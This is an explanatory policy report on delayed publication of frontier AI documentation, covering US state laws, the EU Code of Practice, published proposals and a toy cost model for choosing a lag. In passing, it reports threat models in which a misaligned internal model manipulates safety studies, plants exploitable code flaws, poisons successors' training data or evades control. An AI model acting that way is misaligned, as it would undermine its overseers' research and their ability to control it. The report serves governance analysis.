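# Time-lagged disclosure of frontier AI model documentation: compliance and auditing

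## What is time-lagged disclosure of AI model documentation, and why would anyone want the delay?

Time-lagged disclosure is a rule that lets an AI company keep its documents about a model private for a fixed period, then requires it to publish them. The rule would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several US state laws define these as models trained using more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

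Most of the documents already exist in some form. The best known is the system card, also called a model card, where a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, and it covers many models. Risk reports are newer. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* defines a risk report as a review of the evidence on current and near-future catastrophic risk at an AI company, so each report covers the company rather than a single release.

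Developers mostly publish summaries and keep fuller records of how they trained, tested and safeguarded a model inside the company. A delay matters most for these fuller records. A company that would never publish its complete evaluation results on launch day might agree to publish them some months later.

### The parts of a disclosure rule

Every disclosure rule needs a trigger, the event that starts the clock. It could be the end of training, the first use of the model inside the company (internal deployment), or public release. The choice of trigger can matter more than the number of days in the rule. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for four months before launch, and the rule allows 90 days from launch. The public might not see the documentation until about seven months after staff began using the model. The 90 days are the permitted lag, which can differ from the actual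 lag, the time the document takes to appear.

The rule must also name a recipient, and different recipients can have different dates. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early proposal for reporting by developers, lists as an open question whether timing and frequency should differ between governments and other developers or outside experts. The Model Documentation Form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, already marks each item as meant for downstream providers (firms that build on the model), the EU's AI Office or national authorities. The authorities receive their items only after the AI Office makes a request that states its legal basis and purpose. A developer can therefore complete a document on time without the public ever seeing it.

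The delay can apply to the public alone. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers give auditors and regulators some details immediately, such as an internal model's family, and publish them after a short delay.

Redactions are passages that the developer removes before publication. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline, would allow them for trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. Developers would have to identify each redaction in the public version and briefly justify it. A delay protects the existence of an unannounced product well enough, because that information stops being sensitive once the product is on sale. Redaction is better suited to instructions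 for getting around a safeguard, which may be just as dangerous a year later.

Some extensions, meaning permission to publish later than the permitted lag, are harder to spot. The same outline would let an attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations, subject to a 30-day "right to cure". The text does not explain how this right would work, but such clauses normally give an accused party a set time to fix a violation before any penalty. If this one did, a company could launch a model without a system card, publish the card within 30 days of a complaint and pay no penalty, even though the rule formally allows no lag.

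### Three designs

The simplest design requires publication at release, so a developer cannot launch a model without its documentation. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress took this form in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to disclose, before releasing a new model, which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did in response.

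A rule can instead allow a fixed period after a triggering event. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material modification, which leaves the developer some room to judge whether the 30-day period has begun. *Position* (2025) proposes a longer period, requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" models, each with a model card, one to three months after deploying the corresponding large model. The delay would give developers time to add safeguards to the large model, and researchers would still get the small one while the large one is in heavy use.

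The third design is a fixed schedule, such as a report every quarter, regardless of what the company has launched. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers file disclosures with the government on how far they have automated their own AI research, both every quarter and after any material change. Anthropic has voluntarily committed, in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, to publishing risk reports online with some redactions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the interval as three to six months.

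Quarterly due dates produce an uneven lag. If each report covers all models released up to its due date, a model launched the day before is disclosed almost immediately, while one launched the day after waits about three months. If launches are spread evenly over the quarter, the average wait is between six and seven weeks. A fixed period gives every model the same wait, but someone has to establish when the period began. A calendar due date is never in dispute, though what belongs in the report still depends on facts that only the company knows.

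A disclosure schedule can combine event triggers with fixed intervals. For example, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

### The case for a delay

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued against launch-day deadlines in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* on 27 August 2025. He accepts that attaching new requirements to the system card is convenient, because companies already test models and write cards before a release. But he objects to making the release wait until those requirements are met.

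Greenblatt first argues that companies are often in a great rush to deploy, and that deployment is already complicated. If a document can block a launch, he expects staff to come under heavy pressure to finish it on time regardless of quality, and safety researchers to use their time inefficiently to meet the deadline. He gives no figures for this prediction, but it is easy to believe, because everyone in the company notices when a launch slips by a week, while few outsiders can tell when an evaluation was less thorough than it should have been. One way to check the prediction is to compare it with the dates and contents of the system cards that developers have published.

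He also thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal deployment, at least until AI has large economic effects or visibly contributes to a military build-up. By launch day, the model has very likely been in use inside the company, and somebody could already have stolen it. A document published that day therefore comes after the risk has begun, and the rule may also lead people to think a model is harmless until it goes on sale.

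According to Charnock and colleagues, a misaligned or compromised model used internally for AI research could manipulate safety studies, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. These possible harms don't settle whether internal risk is larger than external risk, as Greenblatt judges it to be. But a rule that starts only at public release would miss any such harm that occurs earlier, and would never cover a model that the company doesn't release. Greenblatt thinks this gap matters most if companies' internal models become far better than the ones they sell, by the equivalent of more than a year of progress at the 2025 pace.

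The argument so far supports separating publication from launch, which a rule could also do by requiring documents earlier. Greenblatt considers a trigger at internal deployment but rejects it for now because it would worsen the rush, the details would become harder to define as training and internal use grow more complex, and companies would resist revealing unreleased models. He favors allowing extra time because it lets a company work out what to disclose and makes it less likely to give away a forthcoming product. He estimates that companies could probably wait a few months without much harm, as long as AI progress does not become drastically faster.

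The worry about leaks has some basis. Charnock and colleagues note that details of model families and computing budgets could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release. But they don't claim that delay would solve every such problem. News that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal use might push rivals to accelerate their own research, even if it came out months later. For such information, they recommend high-level summaries or disclosure to third parties under confidentiality agreements.

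Greenblatt would prefer "something like quarterly" publication. His second choice is a deadline within some period of a release, such as a month. To cover unreleased models, he suggests requiring the next quarterly report to address any model that is clearly more capable than anything the company has released and that the company has used internally for longer than a set time. The rule could apply only above a certain level of capability, and could let the company wait a while before publishing.

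These allowances add up. Suppose the internal-use condition takes two months to meet and the permitted delay is three months. A model that enters internal use on 1 January would meet the condition on 1 March and belong in the report due on 31 March. The public would read about it at the end of June, six months after first use, even though no single part of the rule allows more than three months.

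Greenblatt concedes that the main drawback of a delay is that a company can start to run a risky model before publishing anything about it, whether reports follow a calendar or are due some weeks after release. Outsiders must then treat the previous model's documents as evidence about the current one, which works only while progress is fairly slow and continuous and safeguards have some margin. He would want more frequent reports if AI systems began to speed up AI research greatly. This qualification matters more in 2026 than when he wrote, since Charnock and colleagues describe developers as increasingly relying on highly capable internal models to automate their research. Greenblatt also grants that tying requirements to releases may not be a mistake, because any other routine may prove too hard to establish.

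A reader's reply to the post gave another reason for delay. If risk assessments make public release more expensive, a company may release less and keep its best models to itself, where outsiders can learn least about them.

### The case for publishing at launch

Anthropic took the opposite position on timing some weeks before Greenblatt wrote. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, its policy proposal of 7 July 2025, calls for a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety framework, certify that they comply with it, disclose a system card at deployment, and update the card whenever they substantially revise the model. The accompanying outline also requires a card when a developer adds a substantial new capability to an existing model. To spare small firms, Anthropic suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or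 capital spending.

Neither text considers a delay as an alternative, so neither answers Greenblatt directly. The stated aims are to show the public which companies behave responsibly, to give policymakers evidence on whether they need stricter rules, and to stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were voluntary at the time. A late document could serve all of these aims to some degree, but it would help much less for a customer or researcher who must decide in the first week whether to trust the model.

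Anthropic argues that the law should be light and flexible because evaluation methods become outdated within months. If that is true, it also counts against a long lag, because test results published a year late will come from methods the field has already abandoned. Readers could still use the results to judge whether the company had told the truth, but they would learn little about the risks of the models then in service.

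Launch also works well as a trigger because anyone can see it. If a company starts selling a model without publishing its card, journalists and rivals can notice the same day, but outsiders can't easily tell when internal use began.

Anthropic in effect holds both positions at once. It proposes a card for each model at launch, while its own policy adds periodic risk reports about the company as a whole. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research centre on AI governance, calls these reports valuable for transparency but adds that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Changing the publication date does not reduce this reliance on self-reporting.

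### The case for publishing everything at once

A far more radical proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI development could go badly. *First look* (Axios, 9 July 2026) reports that the group wants to delay the development of superintelligence to 2040, in part by forcing AI companies to be more transparent. Its plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development, with each able to verify what the other is doing.

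Within that agreement, the group favours what it calls total research transparency. Nearly all frontier research, including algorithms, code and documentation, would become public almost immediately. The model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would stay inside guarded data centres, together with much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material. The centres would log everything else in an internal database, and anyone could request an item from it. A cap of roughly one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights hard to smuggle out. An auction would decide the order of requests, and a copy of every released item would go into a free public archive.

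The project's main reason for publication is that secrecy leaves governments with poor advice. If only company employees know the latest results, officials who want to check a safety case (a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to run) have to consult people with a strong interest in the answer. Publication lets academics, rival companies and the general public look for mistakes. The group also expects publication to weaken the race between companies, since a firm gains little from a risky new technique if competitors can copy it at once.

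The AI Futures Project and Greenblatt disagree most sharply about exposing a company's future plans. Greenblatt considers this a drawback and would accept a delay to reduce it. The project considers letting rivals see those plans a large part of the benefit, and a lag of even a few months would restore some of the head start that its proposal is meant to remove. But Greenblatt is writing about rules for companies that compete as they do now, while the project assumes a treaty that limits the pace of research for everyone. Without such a treaty, immediate publication would help any developer, in any country, that did not publish in return.

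The group acknowledges that under its plan, algorithms would probably leak to covert projects. Companies might also avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour in their own models, because they could not hide the results. The group calls this outcome "safety theater". It also expects leading AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch to dislike the idea.

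The project gives very rough estimates of leaks, made by people who say they are not security experts. They estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. This falls to about 47% under a filtered system, in which auditors work inside the data centres and only approved, partly redacted reports come out, and to about 14% if researchers and auditors have to stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside. If these guesses are roughly right, redacted reports protect much less than one might hope, since researchers who go home in the evening remember a good deal. The estimates do not measure the value of a delay, which depends on how quickly the algorithms would leak. The project says it would like forecasts of that speed.

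Delayed publication also carries a risk of safety theatre, though a weaker one. A company that knows any embarrassing results will be published in six months has more time to fix the problem and prepare an explanation, but it still has a reason not to run the test.

### What evidence there is

No law or code known to be in force requires developers to publish the full documentation of a frontier model after a long fixed delay. Existing rules mostly set short deadlines for narrower documents. The main federal proposal in the United States does not appear to be heading towards a long delay either. Its authors split the June 2026 draft into 11 bills, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would require developers to publish information about their frontier models, report safety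 incidents and submit to independent review. The bill is still not law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's two authors was reworking it to add, among other things, disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models.

There is therefore no direct test of whether companies would honour a long delay, and the evidence has to come from similar cases. The shorter deadlines in AI laws and codes cover the relevant companies and kinds of document, but they are recent, and compliance with a 30-day limit doesn't show whether a company would keep a promise after a year, when the staff who wrote the document may have left. Those deadlines also differ from place to place. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills, the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks up to June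 2026, finds disagreement on key definitions and on scope, so compliance with one rule may not predict compliance with another.

Developers' own promises go back further. They show how companies treat a publication date when missing it mostly just causes embarrassment, so they are a poor guide to how companies would behave under a law with fines. The longest records are in other fields, where organisations have faced fixed publication deadlines for years and outsiders have counted how many they met. Those records can show how often organisations miss deadlines and what effect enforcement has. They are less informative about the harm from delay, because a report published a year late in a slow-moving field may still be useful, while a frontier model may have been replaced by then.

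## What publication deadlines do laws and codes already set?

Three American states and the European Union already set deadlines for developers to publish or hand over documents about their frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the state laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now shares most of SB 53's wording, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which also requires a yearly audit. Dunne (2026), writing for a regulatory studies centre at George Washington University, thinks lawmakers probably coordinated the three laws.

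All three states place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That threshold is five times the one Anthropic had suggested. Smaller frontier developers must publish a less detailed version of the release document and report serious incidents.

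### Documents due at release

In each state, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer's report must cover practical matters such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

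These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If a company found that its model gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, these laws might not require it to provide a summary of that finding.

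None of the laws sets a minimum length or level of detail for the summaries, but all forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires a machine-readable format so that others can check claims about models more easily. None of the three states sets a date for publishing the full assessments, so a developer can keep its complete evaluation results private indefinitely. A delayed deadline would matter most for these records.

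In all three laws, deploying a model triggers the duty to publish. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. A preview for even a few paying customers therefore triggers the duty, but months of outside testing or internal use do not.

The trigger is less clear for updates, because the laws don't define "substantially modified". A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. Companies therefore partly decide for themselves what triggers a new report, but their test is public, so outsiders can compare it with what the company later does.

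### Documents with a 30-day lag

New York and Illinois allow the same 30 days as California for publishing a materially modified safety framework. All three states also require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year.

This can leave the public documents reflecting different versions of the framework. Suppose a company loosens its framework on 1 March and launches a model under the new version on 5 March. The transparency report is due on launch day, but the company has until 31 March to publish the new framework. If it waits until then, readers will have only the old framework to compare with the report for nearly four weeks.

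Illinois also sets a 30-day deadline for publishing audit results. California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

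The 30-day publication period starts when the developer receives the auditor's report, and the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it. If a company hires its auditor in June 2028 and receives the report on 1 November, it must publish by 1 December. A breach from early January would then have stayed out of public view for almost eleven months, even though the company met every deadline.

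Both documents concern how a company manages risk in general. An audit report may well discuss a particular model, but the law doesn't require a separate account of each one.

### Documents that go to state governments

The state laws cover internal deployment through reports that the public doesn't see. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, by default every three months.

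The states differ on who can change that interval. California allows "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", which the developer only has to communicate in writing to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the developer can request another schedule, but the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it. The Illinois law also mentions its agency's agreement, but the wording is unclear, and the agreement might apply only to later updates. A California developer that chose to report every six months would have to defend the interval as reasonable but would not need approval beforehand. This deadline gives a developer more freedom to lengthen its own lag than any other state deadline does.

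The duty also applies only if the developer has made an assessment. The developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, but none of the laws specifies how many assessments it must carry out. If it carries out none in a quarter, there may be no summary for that quarter.

The summaries stay confidential. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and directs the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The other two states have similar protections, and none of the three sets a date for making the summaries public. New York's version may contain a drafting error. The duty to send summaries is in section 1422 of the act, but the exemption refers to assessments under section 1421. Someone requesting the documents could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them, although a court might well treat the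 reference as a mistake.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, on much shorter deadlines. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

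Incident reports eventually lead to wider disclosure, because each state must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The first is due in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York, and by January 2029 in Illinois. An incident that a company reports in California in February 2027 would probably first appear in the January 2028 report, about eleven months later and without the company's name. This is the closest the state laws come to a long lag. However, the state writes the report, and the laws provide for sending it to the legislature and governor but do not expressly require publication.

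New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. The developers' disclosure statements cover ownership, addresses and contacts, but not how their models work. The states will publish lists of the companies that have filed, so it should at least be easier to see which companies consider themselves subject to the laws.

### Redactions without an end date

All three states allow the same redactions in published documents. A developer may remove text as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the removed text for five years.

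None of these clauses requires the developer to restore a passage once the reason for secrecy has passed. If a company removes a reference to an unannounced product in March and launches the product in June, it can leave the published document unchanged. The redaction is arguably no longer "necessary", but the laws don't set a procedure for reviewing it. A time-lagged rule would give each redaction a date on which the developer must either publish the passage or justify withholding it again.

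Because of the five-year retention period, the missing text would still exist if a later rule required its release after one or two years. But the retention duty covers only information the developer removed from a published document, not an evaluation record that the developer summarised in a sentence and never included.

Illinois goes further by letting the auditor see unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer must also keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The state may see less than the auditor. A summary in the National Law Review, a legal news site, lists full audit reports as going to the state agency and attorney general, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly says that the developer sends them a redacted copy and that access on request is also subject to redactions.

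### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, and it sets additional duties for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how companies can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory to the code with one of the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing the model on the market. In the report, the company describes how it identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks such models pose. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the report should also cover the model's behaviour and any external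 evaluations, and that the company must update it as risks evolve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company must also carry out the underlying risk process before a significant update to an existing model.

The Code lets a signatory deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report straight away and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. A model could be on sale for three weeks before the regulator has the full document. The extension addresses the launch-day rush that worries Greenblatt, since a company can release on schedule and still have time to finish the paperwork. The interim report and the fixed limit make the extension harder to abuse than an open-ended one.

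The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no deadline for the summary, so even a signatory that accepts the need to publish could do so well after launch.

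Governments receive the Model Documentation Form, a technical record of each model, only when they ask for it. The European Commission's chapter on transparency allows national authorities to obtain information when they need it for supervision. The main example is checking a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another company's model. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to keep the information confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

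The clearest public disclosure duty is in the AI Act, which requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The Commission expects new models to have this summary by the time they reach the EU market. The summary gives some information about where the data came from, but not about how the model performed in safety tests.

The deadlines for reporting incidents to the AI Office are short, like those in the American states. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

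The American states get no fuller account of a newly released model than the public does, because the transparency report is public and contains only summaries. The EU's regulator gets a detailed report at about the time of release, while the public is clearly entitled only to the training summary. If the EU wanted delayed publication, it could start from the detailed report that companies already have to submit, whereas the American states would first have to require one.

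### The duties compared

The table lists the main duties. "Standard grounds" are the reasons for redaction that the three states share: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws.

| Document | Trigger | Permitted lag | Recipient | Redactions | Extension or flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (California, New York, Illinois) | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | None | Public | Standard grounds | None |
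| Modified safety framework (all three states) | Material modification | 30 days | Public | Standard grounds | None |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments (all three states) | Calendar | Every three months | State agency | No specific clause; whole document confidential | California: developer specifies another reasonable schedule. New York: office must agree. Illinois: agency agreement, though wording is unclear |
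| Audit summary and report (Illinois) | Developer receives the auditor's report | 30 days | Public, state agency and attorney general | Standard grounds | None |
| Critical incident report (all three states) | Discovery in California; reasonable belief in New York and Illinois | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if danger is imminent | State agency; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | No specific clause; report confidential | Developer may amend the report later |
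| Yearly incident report by the state (all three states) | Calendar | Up to about a year after an incident | Legislature and governor | Anonymised and aggregated; sensitive information removed | None |
| Registration statement (New York, Illinois) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | None; renewal every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois | State agency; public sees a list of filers | Contact details left off the public list | Earlier renewal after a material change or transfer of ownership |
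| Model Report (EU Code) | Placing a model on the EU market | None | AI Office | Only where national security law requires them | Up to 15 business days with an interim report |
| Summary of the Model Report (EU Code) | Need to assess or reduce systemic risk | No fixed date | Public | Safeguards and sensitive commercial information | None needed |
| Model Documentation Form (EU) | Request from the AI Office | No general lag | AI Office or national authority | Recipient must keep it confidential | None |
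| Training-content summary (EU AI Act) | Placing a model on the EU market | None | Public | Summary need not reveal trade secrets | Later date for existing models |

When these rules set a fixed date for publishing a document about a particular model, that date is the model's release date. The public documents with a 30-day lag cover company policy and compliance. The longer routine interval, three months, applies to summaries that only state officials receive. Lawmakers have mostly handled sensitive information by limiting who sees it, and have rarely required wider publication later.

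These deadlines therefore offer limited evidence about a longer lag. A developer that publishes its system card at launch has a commercial reason to finish on time, because a missing card could hold up the release. A document due a year later is not tied to a launch. The modified framework and the Illinois audit are better comparisons, because the company could miss either deadline and keep selling its models. But both have a lag of only 30 days, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

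### The position in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's applies as of December 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so companies have less than a year's record under it.

California is still working out how to implement the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, lists several choices that will shape implementation, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. The level of detail matters for any future deadline because a company can meet a deadline with a vague framework. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether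 to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment brought it closer to California's law and gave rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

That power could matter more for delayed disclosure than any deadline now in the act. The act allows the office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this clause to require fuller documents some months after release, without a new law. The office has not tried this, and a company could argue that such a rule goes beyond what lawmakers intended.

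The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but parts of it start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the registration and whistleblower duties as starting in 2027, and the framework and audit duties in 2028. Sources disagree about when transparency reports are due. The National Law Review gives 2028, but the act sets that year only for the framework and the audit, which suggests that the reports are due from 2027.

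On that reading, a large developer would have to summarise risk assessments made under its safety framework a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework. This may not matter much in practice, because California already requires a framework and New York soon will. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have together created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states as well as the rest of the country.

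The Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported in July 2025 that the EU's AI Office could enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The office may therefore not yet be able to act on a missing document for an older model.

### Could federal law displace the states?

As of December 2026, no federal law known to be in force overrides the states' publication deadlines. As late as November, Singer and colleagues described the federal government as grappling with similar questions. CSIS notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. But CSIS also sees a growing consensus on publishing safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws already passed.

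The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have changed the state deadlines little in substance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's provisions on frontier models closely tracked the three state laws. Pre-emption, the replacement of state law by federal law, was more contested. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state laws it described, while the Future of Privacy Forum treated pre-emption as a sensitive point that could affect the bill's chances.

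Its narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, aims more directly at a single set of rules. According to the National Law Review, it includes a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state regulation, along with model cards, independent audits and incident reports within 24 hours. If Congress passed it in that form, developers might still publish a card for each model, but by a federal deadline. The effect on confidential reports about internal use, or on New York's power to add publication duties, would depend on which state rules the final text displaced.

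SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government body. A defence contract with strict secrecy terms could therefore prevent a developer from publishing a document that would otherwise be due at release. New York's act has no equivalent clause for contracts.

Developers may also be able to choose federal rules even where federal law doesn't pre-empt state law. California and New York can designate a federal standard for reporting critical incidents, and a company that meets it satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty. Illinois's version is broader. The federal standard must match the state's on incident reports and independent audits, but a company that follows it can count as complying with the whole act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. These conditions don't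 mention the date of the transparency report. Read literally, the act might therefore let companies that opt in follow a later federal publication date instead of the Illinois deadline, provided the federal rule had strong audits and the state had designated it.

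## How long should the delay be?

A longer delay gives a developer's secrets more time to lose their value, but it also makes outsiders wait longer for a full account of models already in use. The right length depends on how quickly the secrets lose value and how much harm the wait causes, both of which are hard to measure.

### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how the two costs interact. The numbers that follow are invented, and only the pattern matters. Let L be the lag in months and C(L) the total cost to society:

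C(L) = K·exp(−L/τ) + h·L

K is the loss if the company publishes immediately, for instance because rivals copy a technique or attackers learn of a weakness. That loss shrinks as the company waits, falling to about 37% of K after τ (tau) months. The last term, h, is the harm from each month that outsiders don't know what the document says.

Waiting slightly longer reduces the first cost at a rate of (K/τ)·exp(−L/τ) a month and raises the second at a rate of h. The best lag, L*, is where the two rates are equal:

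L* = τ·ln(K/(hτ))

With K = 100, τ = 4 months and h = 10, the best lag is about 3.7 months. If AI progress doubles in speed, so that secrets lose their value twice as fast and each month of delay does twice the harm (τ = 2 months, h = 20), the best lag halves to about 1.8 months.

| Lag in months | Total cost at the original pace | Total cost at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 88 | 81 |
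| 2 | 81 | 77 |
| 3 | 77 | 82 |
| 6 | 82 | 125 |
| 12 | 125 | 240 |

At the original pace, any lag between two and six months keeps losses within about 8% of the minimum, so lawmakers wouldn't need to find the exact optimum. But a lag of more than about nine months is worse than publishing immediately, and at double the pace even six months is too long. Three months does fairly well at both paces.

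The exact halving depends on both numbers changing together. If secrets age twice as fast but the harm from ignorance stays the same, the best lag falls only to 3.2 months. If the harm doubles but secrets age at the same rate, the best lag falls to less than one month. The estimate of harm therefore matters more here, and it is probably also harder to make.

Delay is a poor way to protect information that stays sensitive for a long time. With K and h at their original values, the best delay drops to zero once τ reaches ten months, because each month of waiting adds more harm than it removes. If publishing the information immediately would be too dangerous, redacting it is better than delaying it.

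The formula assumes that every month of delay is equally harmful, which may be wrong. Customers and researchers might need the document most in the first weeks after launch. If so, a short delay would cause most of the harm while protecting little, and it would be better to publish at once or wait much longer.

A developer that bears only a fifth of the harm from ignorance would use h = 2 instead of 10 and choose a lag of about ten months. This is a reason not to let developers set their own lag.

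### Two published models

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a similar problem in computer security. A social planner decides how long a software flaw should stay secret, and the company that makes the software decides when to release a patch. In the model, the company typically releases its patch later than would be best for society. The planner should therefore shorten the secret period so that the company releases the patch sooner, sometimes on the same day as the disclosure.

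A long lag also gives developers less reason to fix problems quickly. The formula above doesn't account for this effect on their behaviour. If a developer's testers find a way past a safeguard, the publication date acts as a deadline for fixing it, and a date twelve months away creates little urgency.

Arora and colleagues also find that keeping a vulnerability secret for longer does not always lead to a better patch. If the same holds for documents, giving staff more time, as Greenblatt proposes, won't reliably give the public better ones. The comparison is loose, though, because the quality of a risk assessment is harder to judge than whether a patch closes a hole.

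The third result is that the planner can shorten the secret period further if users can protect themselves before a patch exists. These workarounds sometimes raise the total cost to society, however, because of their effect on users who can't adopt them. In AI, the equivalent of a user with a workaround might be a business that could switch off a risky feature if it knew about the problem.

Fixed disclosure periods for software flaws, such as the 90 days that Google's Project Zero team allows, give developers time to write a patch. That reasoning covers only part of a system card, because a patch doesn't make a benchmark score or a description of training safer to publish. Even for the part it covers, the right date may be later than the day the fix is written. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 finding about Firefox security fixes that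 were public but had not yet reached users. The AI model GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines when a laboratory should release a model's weights. The four options are controlled access, immediate release with safeguards, immediate release with minimal restrictions, and a "defender-first window", in which selected defenders get the model before everyone else. Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute for the withheld model at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time. Attackers may steal the weights, for example, or use a comparable foreign model.

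The window gives defenders a head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts W years, the probability of this is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)W))

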